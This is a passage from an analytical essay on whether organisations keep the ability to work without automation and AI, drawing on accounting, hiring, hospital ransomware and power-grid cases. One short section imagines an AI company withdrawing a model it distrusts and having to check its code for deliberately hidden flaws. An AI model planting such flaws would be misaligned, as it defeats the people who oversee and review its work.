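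Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 or 20 years, the newer techniques had improved enough for surgeons to treat many of those complications with them.

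His example is persuasive because the new method could handle its own failures. A skill that a machine has made redundant may be needed again if people withdraw the machine, unless another machine can replace it, as Canada plans for its payroll. But an agency that withdraws an AI system because people no longer trust software to judge them will need staff who can make those judgements.

AI may also make people more skilled, as the engineering students with a structured method show. Outside the classroom, the evidence is again mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Users improved more slowly if their practice records showed more of a pattern that the paper associates with AI use, except for those linked to the teams of two elite contests. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that AI helps people who use it to practise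 more and holds back those who use it to avoid practising.

People at work usually have more reason to finish a task than to learn from it. But the programmers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. If that held for larger groups and longer tasks, employers could preserve a good deal of skill with little lost time. This would still help only with skills that people continue to use. A caseworker who no longer sees ordinary cases can't learn from them, even with a good tutor.

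There is good evidence that relearning is faster than first learning. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that he could relearn lists of meaningless syllables faster than he had first learned them, and after a month he still saved about a fifth of the time. People tend to keep more of a skill that makes sense to them and that they have used for years. A former caseworker who does badly on the first day back may therefore be much better within weeks, and a single test on that day would understate what the office could do by the end of the month.

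The benefit depends on how many of the staff ever had the skill. Suppose the invented benefits office again has 200 staff who can each decide 25 cases a week by hand when fully practised. If all of them once did the work, return to it at half speed, and recover steadily over eight weeks, the office loses 10,000 decisions compared with a fully practised workforce. Now suppose that half the staff joined after the software arrived and improve steadily from nothing to full speed over 24 weeks. The experienced half loses 5,000 decisions and the newcomers lose 30,000, for a total of 35,000. That total leaves out the time the experienced staff would spend teaching the newcomers.

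## How organisations lose the ability to work without a system

In 2015 a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees stopped using a program that did part of its accountants' work, and discovered that the accountants could no longer do that work properly themselves. Managers had dropped the program because they wanted a single accounting system throughout the company, and the one they chose automated less. The program had not failed, and the company had not cut the accountants' jobs.

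Researchers found the case by chance. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) held 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. They began by asking accountants about automation in general, and some complained that they now had to do by hand what software used to do. Only three interviewees had used both the old program and its replacement. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) added follow-up interviews, bringing the total to 25. According to the first paper, the company had used the program for more than a decade, but according to the later, fuller account, it used the program for seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

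### A step nobody knew about

The program handled the company's clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, whose cost accountants write off over several years. In Finland the amount a business writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, so somebody has to track the difference. Otherwise it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants mostly learn the finer points by doing the work.

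Before 2008 the accountants had done much of this work by hand. With the program, they entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the rest, produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's own form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," recalled one accountant, who had been with the company for 15 years.

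The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had asked for some features before the switch, but couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The company left out the function that allocated depreciation differences, which people had described as a luxury, and nobody did this by hand either. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match.

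These accountants skipped a step because they didn't know it existed, whereas a caseworker who is out of practice still knows there are claims to decide. Counting staff or completed reports would not have revealed the problem. An organisation that wants to keep a fallback therefore needs a list of everything its software does, as well as people who could do it.

Consultants from the firm that had sold the old program traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open old client files in the discontinued program, so they copied its forms into Excel and worked out how it had calculated its figures. They also wrote their own manuals. Managers organised workshops, sent staff on courses run by the chamber of commerce, and made attendance compulsory.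 By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rebuilding therefore took roughly two years, although the company served its clients throughout and nobody recorded when the work reached an acceptable level. It could have taken much longer, but the seller was still in business and still had experts, the old program still opened, and the team leader and the head of the accounting centre both knew the subject. The company's own specialist on the program was unhappy with the decision and had left soon after it.

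Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. They also disliked the change, which had given them more work, and nobody had tested their skills before or after it. One of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so she had never learned it rather than forgotten it. The missing allocations, however, are evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Professionals who were legally responsible for the reports had left out a necessary part of them, and only outsiders noticed.

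### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback model, a diagram of how each factor raises or lowers others. It starts with a burdensome task, which people can make easier in two ways. They can work at it attentively, which in this case meant following each step, keeping up with the tax rules and checking the results. This builds their skill, which makes the task easier only after a delay. Or they can let software do it, which makes the task easier at once.

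People could in principle do both. They could use the software and spend the time they saved on understanding its results, as some of the accountants said one ought to. According to the model, though, relying on software tends to crowd out attention:

1. The software does the task well, so people rely on it more.
2. Nothing goes wrong, and they stop worrying about it.
3. They pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the results.
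4. They forget what they knew, and newcomers never learn it.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand, which makes the software more attractive.

In a second vicious circle, the software improves the company's performance, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and staff become even less attentive. As a precaution, the Finnish company had appointed its specialist to attend outside courses and teach the other staff. But it only encouraged the others to attend outside courses, and nobody assessed what they knew. One accountant often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software would apply any new rule anyway.

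The loss stayed hidden because people usually notice a lack of skill through mistakes, and the program prevented those. Questions from the tax office, once routine, became rare, and when one did arrive, an accountant could copy out the answer the program had prepared. To the managers, the service seemed to be improving while the staff were losing the ability to provide it themselves. The program could also explain its calculations. The accountants rarely used this function, but knowing it was available made them more comfortable about being unable to explain the calculations themselves.

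On this account, excellent software is worse for an organisation's ability to work without it than mediocre software, because mediocre software makes errors that would at least keep people checking. This fits Bainbridge's point about the most reliable machines, and it suggests that organisations will lose this ability faster as AI improves.

The model has no numbers, so it can't predict how fast any of this happens. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built it from the same interviews that it explains. Other professional accountants found it relevant to their own work, which suggests that it is plausible and useful but doesn't show that it is true. A better test would follow several firms that use the same software, only some of which make staff do part of the work by hand, and compare how the two groups cope without the software.

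These cycles of skill loss can be broken. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that in hospitals, outside pressure to maintain professional standards could outweigh managers' complacency. Regulators already require airline pilots to practise. Once the Finnish managers knew about the problem, they changed how the teams shared knowledge and looked for ways to automate the repetitive parts of the work again without losing the rest.

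### Staff who leave and juniors who never arrive

An organisation can lose the ability to work without a system even if none of its staff forget how. Canada lost experienced pay advisers when it moved their work to a new centre, and ordinary turnover has the same effect more slowly. Suppose the invented benefits office keeps its staff at 200, but a tenth of them leave each year and the office replaces them with people who have never decided a claim by hand. If old and new staff are equally likely to leave, about 96 of the original 200 will remain after seven years, and about 24 after 20.

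An organisation loses the ability to work without a system only if newcomers don't learn the work. Where a profession trains its juniors on simpler cases, an employer that automates those cases may hire fewer juniors, and will then have fewer experienced people ten years later.

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if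 it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the gap had been 15%. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline among the young was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the results, adds that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge available in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. If employers want knowledge gained through practice while hiring fewer of the people who might acquire it, they are relying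 on workers who have already been trained.

Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But it persists when technology firms are excluded, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that year, so a decline that started much earlier would need another explanation.

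Canadian figures appear to show the opposite. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent changes reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population shifts or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study also found little sign that AI caused young people's difficulties in finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

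The American and Canadian results conflict less than they seem to, and mostly over the cause. Total employment in the American sample grew too, even in the most exposed occupations. According to the Canadian website Redim's summary of Mehdi and Frenette's data, coding jobs grew mainly among people aged 30 to 49 and stagnated among those under 30. Research described in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* also found Canadian employers more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI.

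Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be only indirect evidence that organisations have lost the ability to work without AI, because payroll records show jobs, not abilities. The people who could take over from a machine today are mostly experienced workers, and their employment has held up. Any shortage would appear later, when they retire. It might not appear at all if employers trained the smaller number of recruits well, or if young people learned the work elsewhere. The gap could also understate the problem, since juniors who do get hired may let AI do the tasks that used to teach beginners, and some of the experiments on programmers suggest that they learn less as a result. But many of the jobs may be in functions that could simply stop if the AI were switched off. To find out what organisations have lost, researchers would have to test people hired before and after AI arrived on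 the same work, without AI.

### Records and experts outside the organisation

The Finnish accountants could reconstruct the program's method because it followed tax law, which they could look up, and because it left forms they could copy. An organisation that withdraws a machine-learning model may have neither. A model trained on thousands of past decisions has no rulebook, and a caseworker can't learn how to decide a case from its files of numerical settings. The caseworker needs the evidence in each case and some explanation of why earlier cases turned out as they did. If the system stored only its conclusions, the people who take over have to start again.

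Old conclusions can also mislead staff. *AI Debris* uses the term "data debris" for classifications that stay in an organisation's records after it has withdrawn the system that produced them. An official who finds a high risk score in a file may treat the claimant with suspicion, without knowing that the score came from a discredited program. The program then still influences a decision made by hand. As with Robodebt's averaged debts, an agency can easily find such entries only if the system labelled them.

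Some organisations keep no experts of their own because they expect to hire them when necessary. The Finnish company did this successfully, using consultants from the old program's seller. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that depending on outsiders gives them bargaining power. Many customers may also rely on the same few people.

Suppose ten firms use the same program, and each plans to call in the same team of consultants, who need four weeks to get a firm working by hand. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but if all ten firms drop the program in the same week, the last one waits 36 weeks for the team to arrive. Firms are likely to drop it together, because a fault serious enough to make one withdraw the program will often give the others the same reason. The problem could be worse with AI, because organisations in quite different industries may rely on the same model.

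Older software shows how a shortage of experts can affect an organisation. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* cites the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, on essential government systems that still run on old programming languages such as COBOL. Too few people can maintain these systems, which puts the agencies' work at risk and raises the cost of modernising. The agencies need these experts both to keep the old systems running and to replace them. The analogy with automation is imperfect because COBOL programmers became scarce as the industry moved to other languages, not because a machine was doing their work.

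### What the recent papers add

Two of the 2026 papers name this kind of loss, but neither adds much evidence that it happens. *AI Debris* calls it "capability debris" and proposes a sensible test for it: whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system. An auditor could check this by looking at error rates in manual work, but the paper contains no such measurements. It relies on Bainbridge's argument, research into people's excessive trust in machines, and the 2018 report about the Finnish company, so it is not independent support for the Finnish finding.

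The two main examples in *AI Debris* don't show a loss of skill either. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for scoring job applicants after the tool learned to mark down women, and *AI Debris* acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible childcare benefit fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused. The Dutch records document the debts, the cabinet's resignation and the slow compensation, but not whether officials had become worse at assessing claims.

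*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* also synthesises other people's research. It describes a sequence in which AI produces convincing work, managers conclude that it has replaced their staff's abilities, and firms then hire less and depend more on outside suppliers. In the later steps, unwritten knowledge disappears, fewer people get trained, and eventually whole economies become fragile. The early steps have decent evidence behind them. Salesforce, for example, has said that AI reduced its need to hire in engineering and customer service. The loss of knowledge inside firms is plausible, and something like it happened in the Finnish case, but the fragility of whole economies is conjecture.

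The paper also argues that managers are wrong to think AI can do the work, citing studies of coding tools from 2025 and earlier. Much of that evidence is now out of date because of newer models. But people can lose a skill whether or not AI can do the work. The Finnish program could do the accountants' work, which is why they stopped learning it.

### Could an AI company go back to writing its own code?

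Software development at the leading AI companies is a good test of these ideas because AI now writes most of their code. In January 2026, Anthropic said AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code, according to a Fortune report cited in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. For Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the figure was about 90%, and the head of that team said AI wrote all of his code.

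If such a company stopped using AI to write code, it would still have much of what it needs to work without it. Programmers can work with an ordinary text editor, and the tools that turn code into running software don't need AI. The records are in better shape than in most offices, because code is written in languages designed for people to read and companies normally keep every earlier version. Automated tests would catch some mistakes, and nobody would need new legal authority.

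The company would also still have programmers, many of whom learned before AI could do much of the job. They have stayed closer to the work than the Finnish accountants did. In the same Fortune report, people still gave the AI instructions, chose among its results, reviewed and edited them, and fitted them into larger systems. That preserves some knowledge, but reading code doesn't give the same practice as writing it. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may lose the ability to do the work themselves, as accountants did when they nearly always trusted the report.

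It is harder to judge whether a company would have enough programmers to work without AI, and this can't be worked out from the share of code that AI writes. Programmers who could complete 100 changes a week by hand might complete 120 with AI, or 400, and AI could be writing 90% of the code in both cases. Without AI, they could complete 83% of their usual changes in the first case and 25% in the second.

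A trial that METR ran in 2025 shows how to measure whether people can still work without a system. Experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, on large projects they knew well, and were 19% slower with it. METR was testing whether AI made them more productive, but the result also means that they could have given it up without losing speed. The result would probably be very different with today's models. An AI company could repeat the trial with its own staff to learn how much of its current output they could sustain without AI.

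The company wouldn't have to keep making all 400 changes a week. Repairing security flaws and keeping existing services running can't wait long, but most new features can. If 80 of the 400 changes were urgent, programmers who could manage 100 would be able to keep the service going, though the company would fall behind its competitors.

That assumes they could repair unfamiliar code as fast as code they had written themselves. A program often depends on things not visible in the part someone is editing, such as an old promise to customers that a feature will keep working in a certain way. A change can pass every test and still break that promise. Someone usually remembered the reason for the code when people wrote it, but if AI wrote it, the reason may exist only in the instructions it received and the notes it made, if the company kept them. As with the accountants' missing step, the staff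 might not know what to look for.

For now, returning to human coding looks slow and expensive but possible, and it depends heavily on people who learned the job before AI took over most of it. As they leave, the company will rely more on recruits who have always worked with AI. It could slow the loss of coding skill by having these recruits write and repair some real code without AI.

The reason for stopping also matters. If the company gave up an AI model because it was too expensive, the code it had written could stay. If the company no longer trusted the model, people would have to check that code. Suppose the model had written 10 million lines and a careful reader gets through 200 an hour. Reading them all would take 50,000 hours, or about a month for 300 programmers working on nothing else, and they could still miss a flaw that someone or something had deliberately hidden. A different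 model could do the reading, provided the company had no reason to distrust that one too.

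## Whether a fallback that exists on paper works when needed

An organisation can find out whether its staff could manage without a system by switching it off for a while, but few do. Usually the fallback is nominal, meaning that it exists only in a document, as a list of names or a promise to return to manual work. A working fallback has kept the function going at an acceptable level, under conditions like those in which people would need it. Canada's payroll officials had only a nominal fallback when they launched Phoenix, because nobody had tested their contingency plan.

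Sudden outages can show whether an organisation's fallback works, because nobody chooses the date or picks the best staff for the shift. In an outage, as in a deliberate withdrawal, staff have to do the work another way. But an outage doesn't follow a decision that the system was doing harm, and it often takes out email and telephones that a careful withdrawal would leave running.

### Hospitals without their computers

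Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers, usually so that criminals can demand payment. An attack can cut a hospital off from its patient records, test results, scans and telephones in one night. Hospital software also does work that people used to do, such as sending a doctor's order to the pharmacy and checking that a nurse has the right drug for the patient.

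In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) measured what happens to American patients when these systems go down. They linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Their earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compares those hospitals with others in the same state, excluding nearby ones because they take in patients whom an attacked hospital turns away.

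In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of hospital patients fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). But the in-hospital death rate rose by 34–38% among patients who were already admitted when the attack began. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cite the same research team's estimate that the attacks killed between 69 and 76 Medicare patients over six years.

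The fallback would have seemed to work fairly well to someone who counted only patients. Clinicians were there but couldn't get at the information and equipment they needed, so a staff shortage doesn't explain the harm. McGlave and colleagues found no relative fall in the number of clinicians at work, though Medicare revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging dropped by 44% in the first week.

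In October 2021 an attack locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed Israeli hospital that kept almost no paper records. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compares the eight weeks after the attack with the same period in 2019, before the pandemic.

| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency visits | 2,480 | 2,084 | 84% |
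| Operations | 243 | 143 | 59% |
| Outpatient imaging | 2,526 | 2,014 | 80% |
| Births | 86.3 | 78.6 | 91% |
| Heart catheterisations | 26.9 | 27.6 | 103% |

The differences in births and heart catheterisations could be due to chance. The hospital protected urgent work by postponing operations that could wait and sending some patients elsewhere. At first, staff didn't know which patients were on their wards. They wrote orders by hand, carried blood samples to the laboratory and photographed scans with their phones. Technicians restored the laboratory system first, then the scan archive in the second week, patient records in the fourth and email after eight weeks.

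A cyberattack on six hospitals in Vermont and upstate New York in 2020 had similar effects. *System outage alert*, an account by three of the surgeons in Vascular Specialist, reports that patient volume fell by about 20% and that operating rooms ran at 60–70% of capacity. Communication was one of the first things to fail, because managers could no longer email staff. Some attacks do much less damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals lost about 6% of their admissions a day during the 2017 attack.

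### Ireland's plans for other emergencies

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), discovered a cyberattack in the early hours of 14 May 2021 and shut down all its computer systems to contain it. Staff immediately lost email, networked telephones, patient records and laboratory systems. According to The Stack, a technology publication, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services.

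According to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), technicians had restored about half of the HSE's applications after a month and took more than four months to restore 99%. Recovery would probably have taken considerably longer if the attackers had not released the key to the locked files within a week.

The HSE had handled emergencies including storms, a nurses' strike and the pandemic, but its managers had written their crisis plans assuming that essential computer systems would keep running. They had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. Staff often couldn't reach the recovery instructions because nobody had printed them. PwC also found no evidence that anyone had ever audited the service's ability to keep treating patients through a disruption.

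Some of the fallback worked. Clinicians in some hospitals had rehearsed the switch to paper and made it smoothly, and community staff who still used paper charts adapted quickly. Other staff had never worked on paper and risked missing information because the forms set it out differently. In many places staff improvised, using runners to carry samples and test results and whiteboards to show free beds. One surgeon asked where a patient was, though the patient had already had the operation.

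PwC judged that the parts of the health service still relying on paper were arguably the best equipped to cope with a long outage. It also took this as a sign of how badly the service needed to modernise. Both can be true, so keeping a fallback simply by modernising slowly has a serious drawback.

### Nurses and doctors who had never used paper charts

Ascension, a Catholic chain of 140 American hospitals, lost access to its records and ordering systems on 8 May 2024 and did not fully restore its records until 14 June. By the end of the first day, nurses at one hospital had organised a crash course in paper charting, according to National Nurses United, a union. Some older nurses remembered how to chart on paper, but many newer ones had never done it. In Baltimore, nurses in a newborn unit faxed their medication lists to the pharmacy every shift for four weeks. One told The Baltimore Banner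 that she had never used a fax machine, and that they had trained for outages lasting hours.

Young doctors had similar trouble. Many of the trainees in Vermont had never written a prescription by hand. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of surgical trainees after an attack on a trauma centre. Trainees who were competent with digital systems struggled with manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them.

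People who had never used paper could learn to, but they were slower, made more mistakes at first and needed older colleagues to show them how. This evidence comes mostly from interviews and surveys, and nobody seems to have timed these workers. Fewer colleagues will be able to teach them as people who worked before computers retire.

Experience with paper charts wasn't enough, either, without the systems that had made them useful. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse in Kansas who had used paper for about half her career, nearly gave a patient the wrong drug because she couldn't scan it as usual. She told KFF Health News' *Experts* that hospitals once had systems for getting paper orders to other departments promptly, and that "those have all gone away".

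Accounts like hers come from staff who were in dispute with their employer, and reporters couldn't check them against patient records. But the accounts fit the Irish review. A pharmacy manager at another health system also told KFF Health News that most emergency plans covered outages of one to three days. The Ascension outage lasted more than five weeks.

### Restoring electricity by hand in Ukraine

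On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. Operators lost remote control first, because the attackers had taken it over. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, describes how operators switched to manual mode. Crews worked the equipment at the substations by hand, and customers had power again within several hours.

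The affected customers had no electricity for those hours, and then their normal supply returned. E-ISAC notes that the attack affected only a very small share of the country's consumers. The companies took much longer to recover. They were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later, according to a US government report quoted by NDTV.

Manual work restored nearly all of the service in Ukraine but only some of it in the hospitals, largely because the tasks were different. A switch closed by hand carries as much electricity as one closed by a computer, and it usually stays closed, so a crew can reconnect thousands of homes and move on. In a hospital, somebody has to write, carry and check every order, and just as many orders come in the next day. Deciding benefit claims is more like the hospital's work, so Ukraine's success doesn't suggest that a benefits office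 could do equally well.

The Ukrainian crews also had equipment they could operate by hand. If an electricity company installed switches that only a computer could operate, it would not have this fallback, however skilled its crews were.

### Three AI services down on the same day

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to rival companies, all went down at about the same time (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini (Kapoor, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*). Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. OpenAI marked the problem as resolved the same day.

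Complaints don't show how much of the normal service was still working, because many people who see an error message don't report it. They also don't show what users did instead. The AI's answers failed first, but the effect on work would depend on what people were using them for. An employee whose assistant stops working can often do something else until it comes back, so an outage of a few hours is a weak test of whether an office could do without AI.

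The outage is more informative about backup suppliers. A company that planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude would have found both unavailable. The three services may have shared some infrastructure, people leaving one may have overloaded the others, or the timing may have been a coincidence. If people switching services caused the overload, using the fallback would have spread the failure.

Companies could learn more from their own records of that day. For example, a firm that uses AI to answer customers could compare how many enquiries its staff resolved during the outage with the number resolved in the same hours a week earlier, and check a sample of the answers for mistakes. This would give it at least a rough measure of how well its fallback works, without running a separate test.

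### Why coping for a few days is not enough

Hospitals cope with an outage partly by postponing work. Hillel Yaffe performed about 100 fewer operations a week for eight weeks, or 800 in total. If it had to make up all of them itself and could do 10% more than usual, it would need about 33 weeks. If it returned to paper permanently and operated at the same reduced rate, it would fall about 5,200 operations short every year, with no later period in which to catch up.

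The attacked hospitals also relied on their neighbours. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the emergency patients whom attacked ones lost. That works only if the neighbours still have their computers. If a serious fault forced every hospital in a region to withdraw the same AI system, each would be short of capacity when the others asked it for help. Even in a single attack the neighbours can suffer. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. (McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients at neighbouring hospitals generally.)

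People also make efforts in an emergency that they can't sustain. Irish staff were already tired from the pandemic when the attack began, and PwC warned that prolonged stress leads to burnout and mistakes. Ireland also had help from its armed forces and from companies, some of which worked for free. Many of its workarounds were suited to losing one system for a short time. Staff later had to type stacks of paper notes into the computers, which made sense only because the computers were coming back.

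In other ways an outage is harder than a withdrawal. Nobody at Hillel Yaffe had a day's notice. An agency that plans to withdraw an AI system can first train staff, hire more people and print the records, then keep email running and switch off one office at a time. A hospital that did badly in its first week without computers might do much better after a year's preparation. A permanent withdrawal depends on what an organisation can sustain or build, rather than on what it can do at once in an outage.

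### What European law requires

Organisations can deliberately maintain their fallback. If enough of them do, the claim that heavier reliance on AI erodes fallback capacity will be wrong, or true only of careless organisations. Two European laws come close to requiring organisations to maintain a fallback.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, and ignore or reverse its recommendations. The Act also requires a stop button that halts the system in a safe state.

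A system can stop in a safe state and still leave benefit claims undecided, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to keep caseworkers who could decide them. Under Article 15, developers can choose to make a system more robust with backup or fail-safe plans, but this provision concerns technical reliability.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The delay would not add a duty to keep a substitute.

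The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit plan if it depends on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

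DORA's exit-plan rule requires a bank to have a substitute, and the testing requirement makes the rule harder to satisfy with a document alone. But the substitute can be another supplier's AI, so a bank could comply fully and still employ nobody who could assess a loan without AI. A second supplier would be enough if the first went bankrupt or raised its prices, but not if the bank had to stop using AI to assess loans. The rule also applies only to outside suppliers, so a model the bank built and ran itself would fall under DORA's general continuity rules instead.

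### Practice, drills and work kept for people

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the research on the Finnish accountants, thinks it is too late to avoid relying on technology. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets* he says the question is which skills people should keep, and he gives airline pilots as an example. Keeping skills takes deliberate effort, Yao explains, because each task people successfully hand over can remove another chance to practice, so the losses build up.

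Aviation has the longest experience with deliberate practice. Pilots have to meet rules on recent takeoffs and landings, and they can also turn off the automation in good conditions and fly by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice mattered more than total experience, which supports frequent practice over a single course at the start of a career. But they didn't assign pilots to practise, so better pilots might simply have flown by hand more often.

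Hospitals don't hold enough downtime drills, in which staff rehearse working without their computers. Vascular Specialist cites a report that only 37% of hospitals ran a cyberattack exercise every year, and Dorosti, Soheili and colleagues (2026) say in *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* that nurses often lack formal training for such attacks. Even a discussion around a table can be useful. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes one in which clinicians recalled the chaos of switching to paper at night, with nobody clearly in charge. They suggested kit bags and short instruction cards like those that hospitals use for major accidents.

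Some evidence suggests that rehearsal works. In Ireland, the switch to paper went best where staff had practised it. The national crisis team also met within hours of the attack because it had been meeting throughout the pandemic. But these observations come from a single event, and well-run hospitals may both hold more drills and cope better for other reasons. A better study would compare death rates during attacks at hospitals that had held realistic drills with those at similar hospitals that had not.

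The third approach is to keep a share of ordinary cases for people. Ireland's community staff did this unintentionally, because they did not yet have digital records. The hints from the colonoscopy studies are mixed. Doctors in both Okumura and colleagues' study and the Polish one still did some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors appeared to get worse.

Suppose the invented benefits office has its staff decide 5% of its 10,000 weekly cases by hand. If each person can decide 25 cases a week, those 500 cases would take 20 people working full time. If the office shared them among all 200 staff, each person would decide two or three a week. The office should choose the cases at random, because staff who see only simple claims won't be ready for difficult ones. With a random sample, the office can also compare people's decisions with the software's and may discover a fault before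 it harms thousands of claimants.

Having people decide 5% of the cases preserves their skill but does little to ensure that the office has enough staff to decide the rest. If the office cut its staff to the 20 people needed for that 5%, they could decide only 5% of the claims when the software was switched off. Managers who present a share of human-decided cases as their fallback should therefore also say how quickly they could expand that share.

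### What a reserve costs, and who would pay

Losses from ransomware give a rough idea of what a fallback is worth. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs an average American hospital US$1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total. About 4% of hospitals suffered an attack over six years, or about 0.7% a year. A hospital that considered only its lost revenue would therefore pay no more than about US$10,000 a year for a fallback that prevented the whole loss. That might pay for printed forms and a small drill, but not for an extra nurse.

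The hospital's accounts do not include the patients who died. Between 69 and 76 deaths across 163 attacked hospitals is a little under one death for every two hospitals. If preventing a death is worth US$10 million, a round number lower than some US agencies use, the deaths add about US$4.4 million per attacked hospital. At the same annual risk, that would justify about US$30,000 a year, three times as much as the lost revenue would.

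These figures are probably too low. They exclude deaths among other patients, the harm from delayed treatment, and the legal and technical costs of an attack. The number of attacks on health care also more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. And a hospital that can work on paper is better prepared for power cuts, software faults, and a decision to withdraw a system. Even if the true value were ten times higher, it would justify spending on good preparation and some protected time for practice, but not on a second workforce kept on standby for computer failures.

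It makes sense, then, to spend most on the part of a function that can't wait. Hillel Yaffe kept births and heart procedures close to normal while it did far fewer operations overall. A benefits office could likewise aim to pay people who would otherwise go hungry and accept a backlog elsewhere. The case for a reserve is also stronger where nobody else could step in. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found similar falls in first-week admissions at rural and urban hospitals, of 14.7% and 16.9%. But Straw and colleagues report that patients of attacked rural hospitals had to travel four to seven times as far to reach one that was still working normally, so the same loss of service is more dangerous there. By contrast, a company that uses AI to write advertisements can publish fewer of them for a while.

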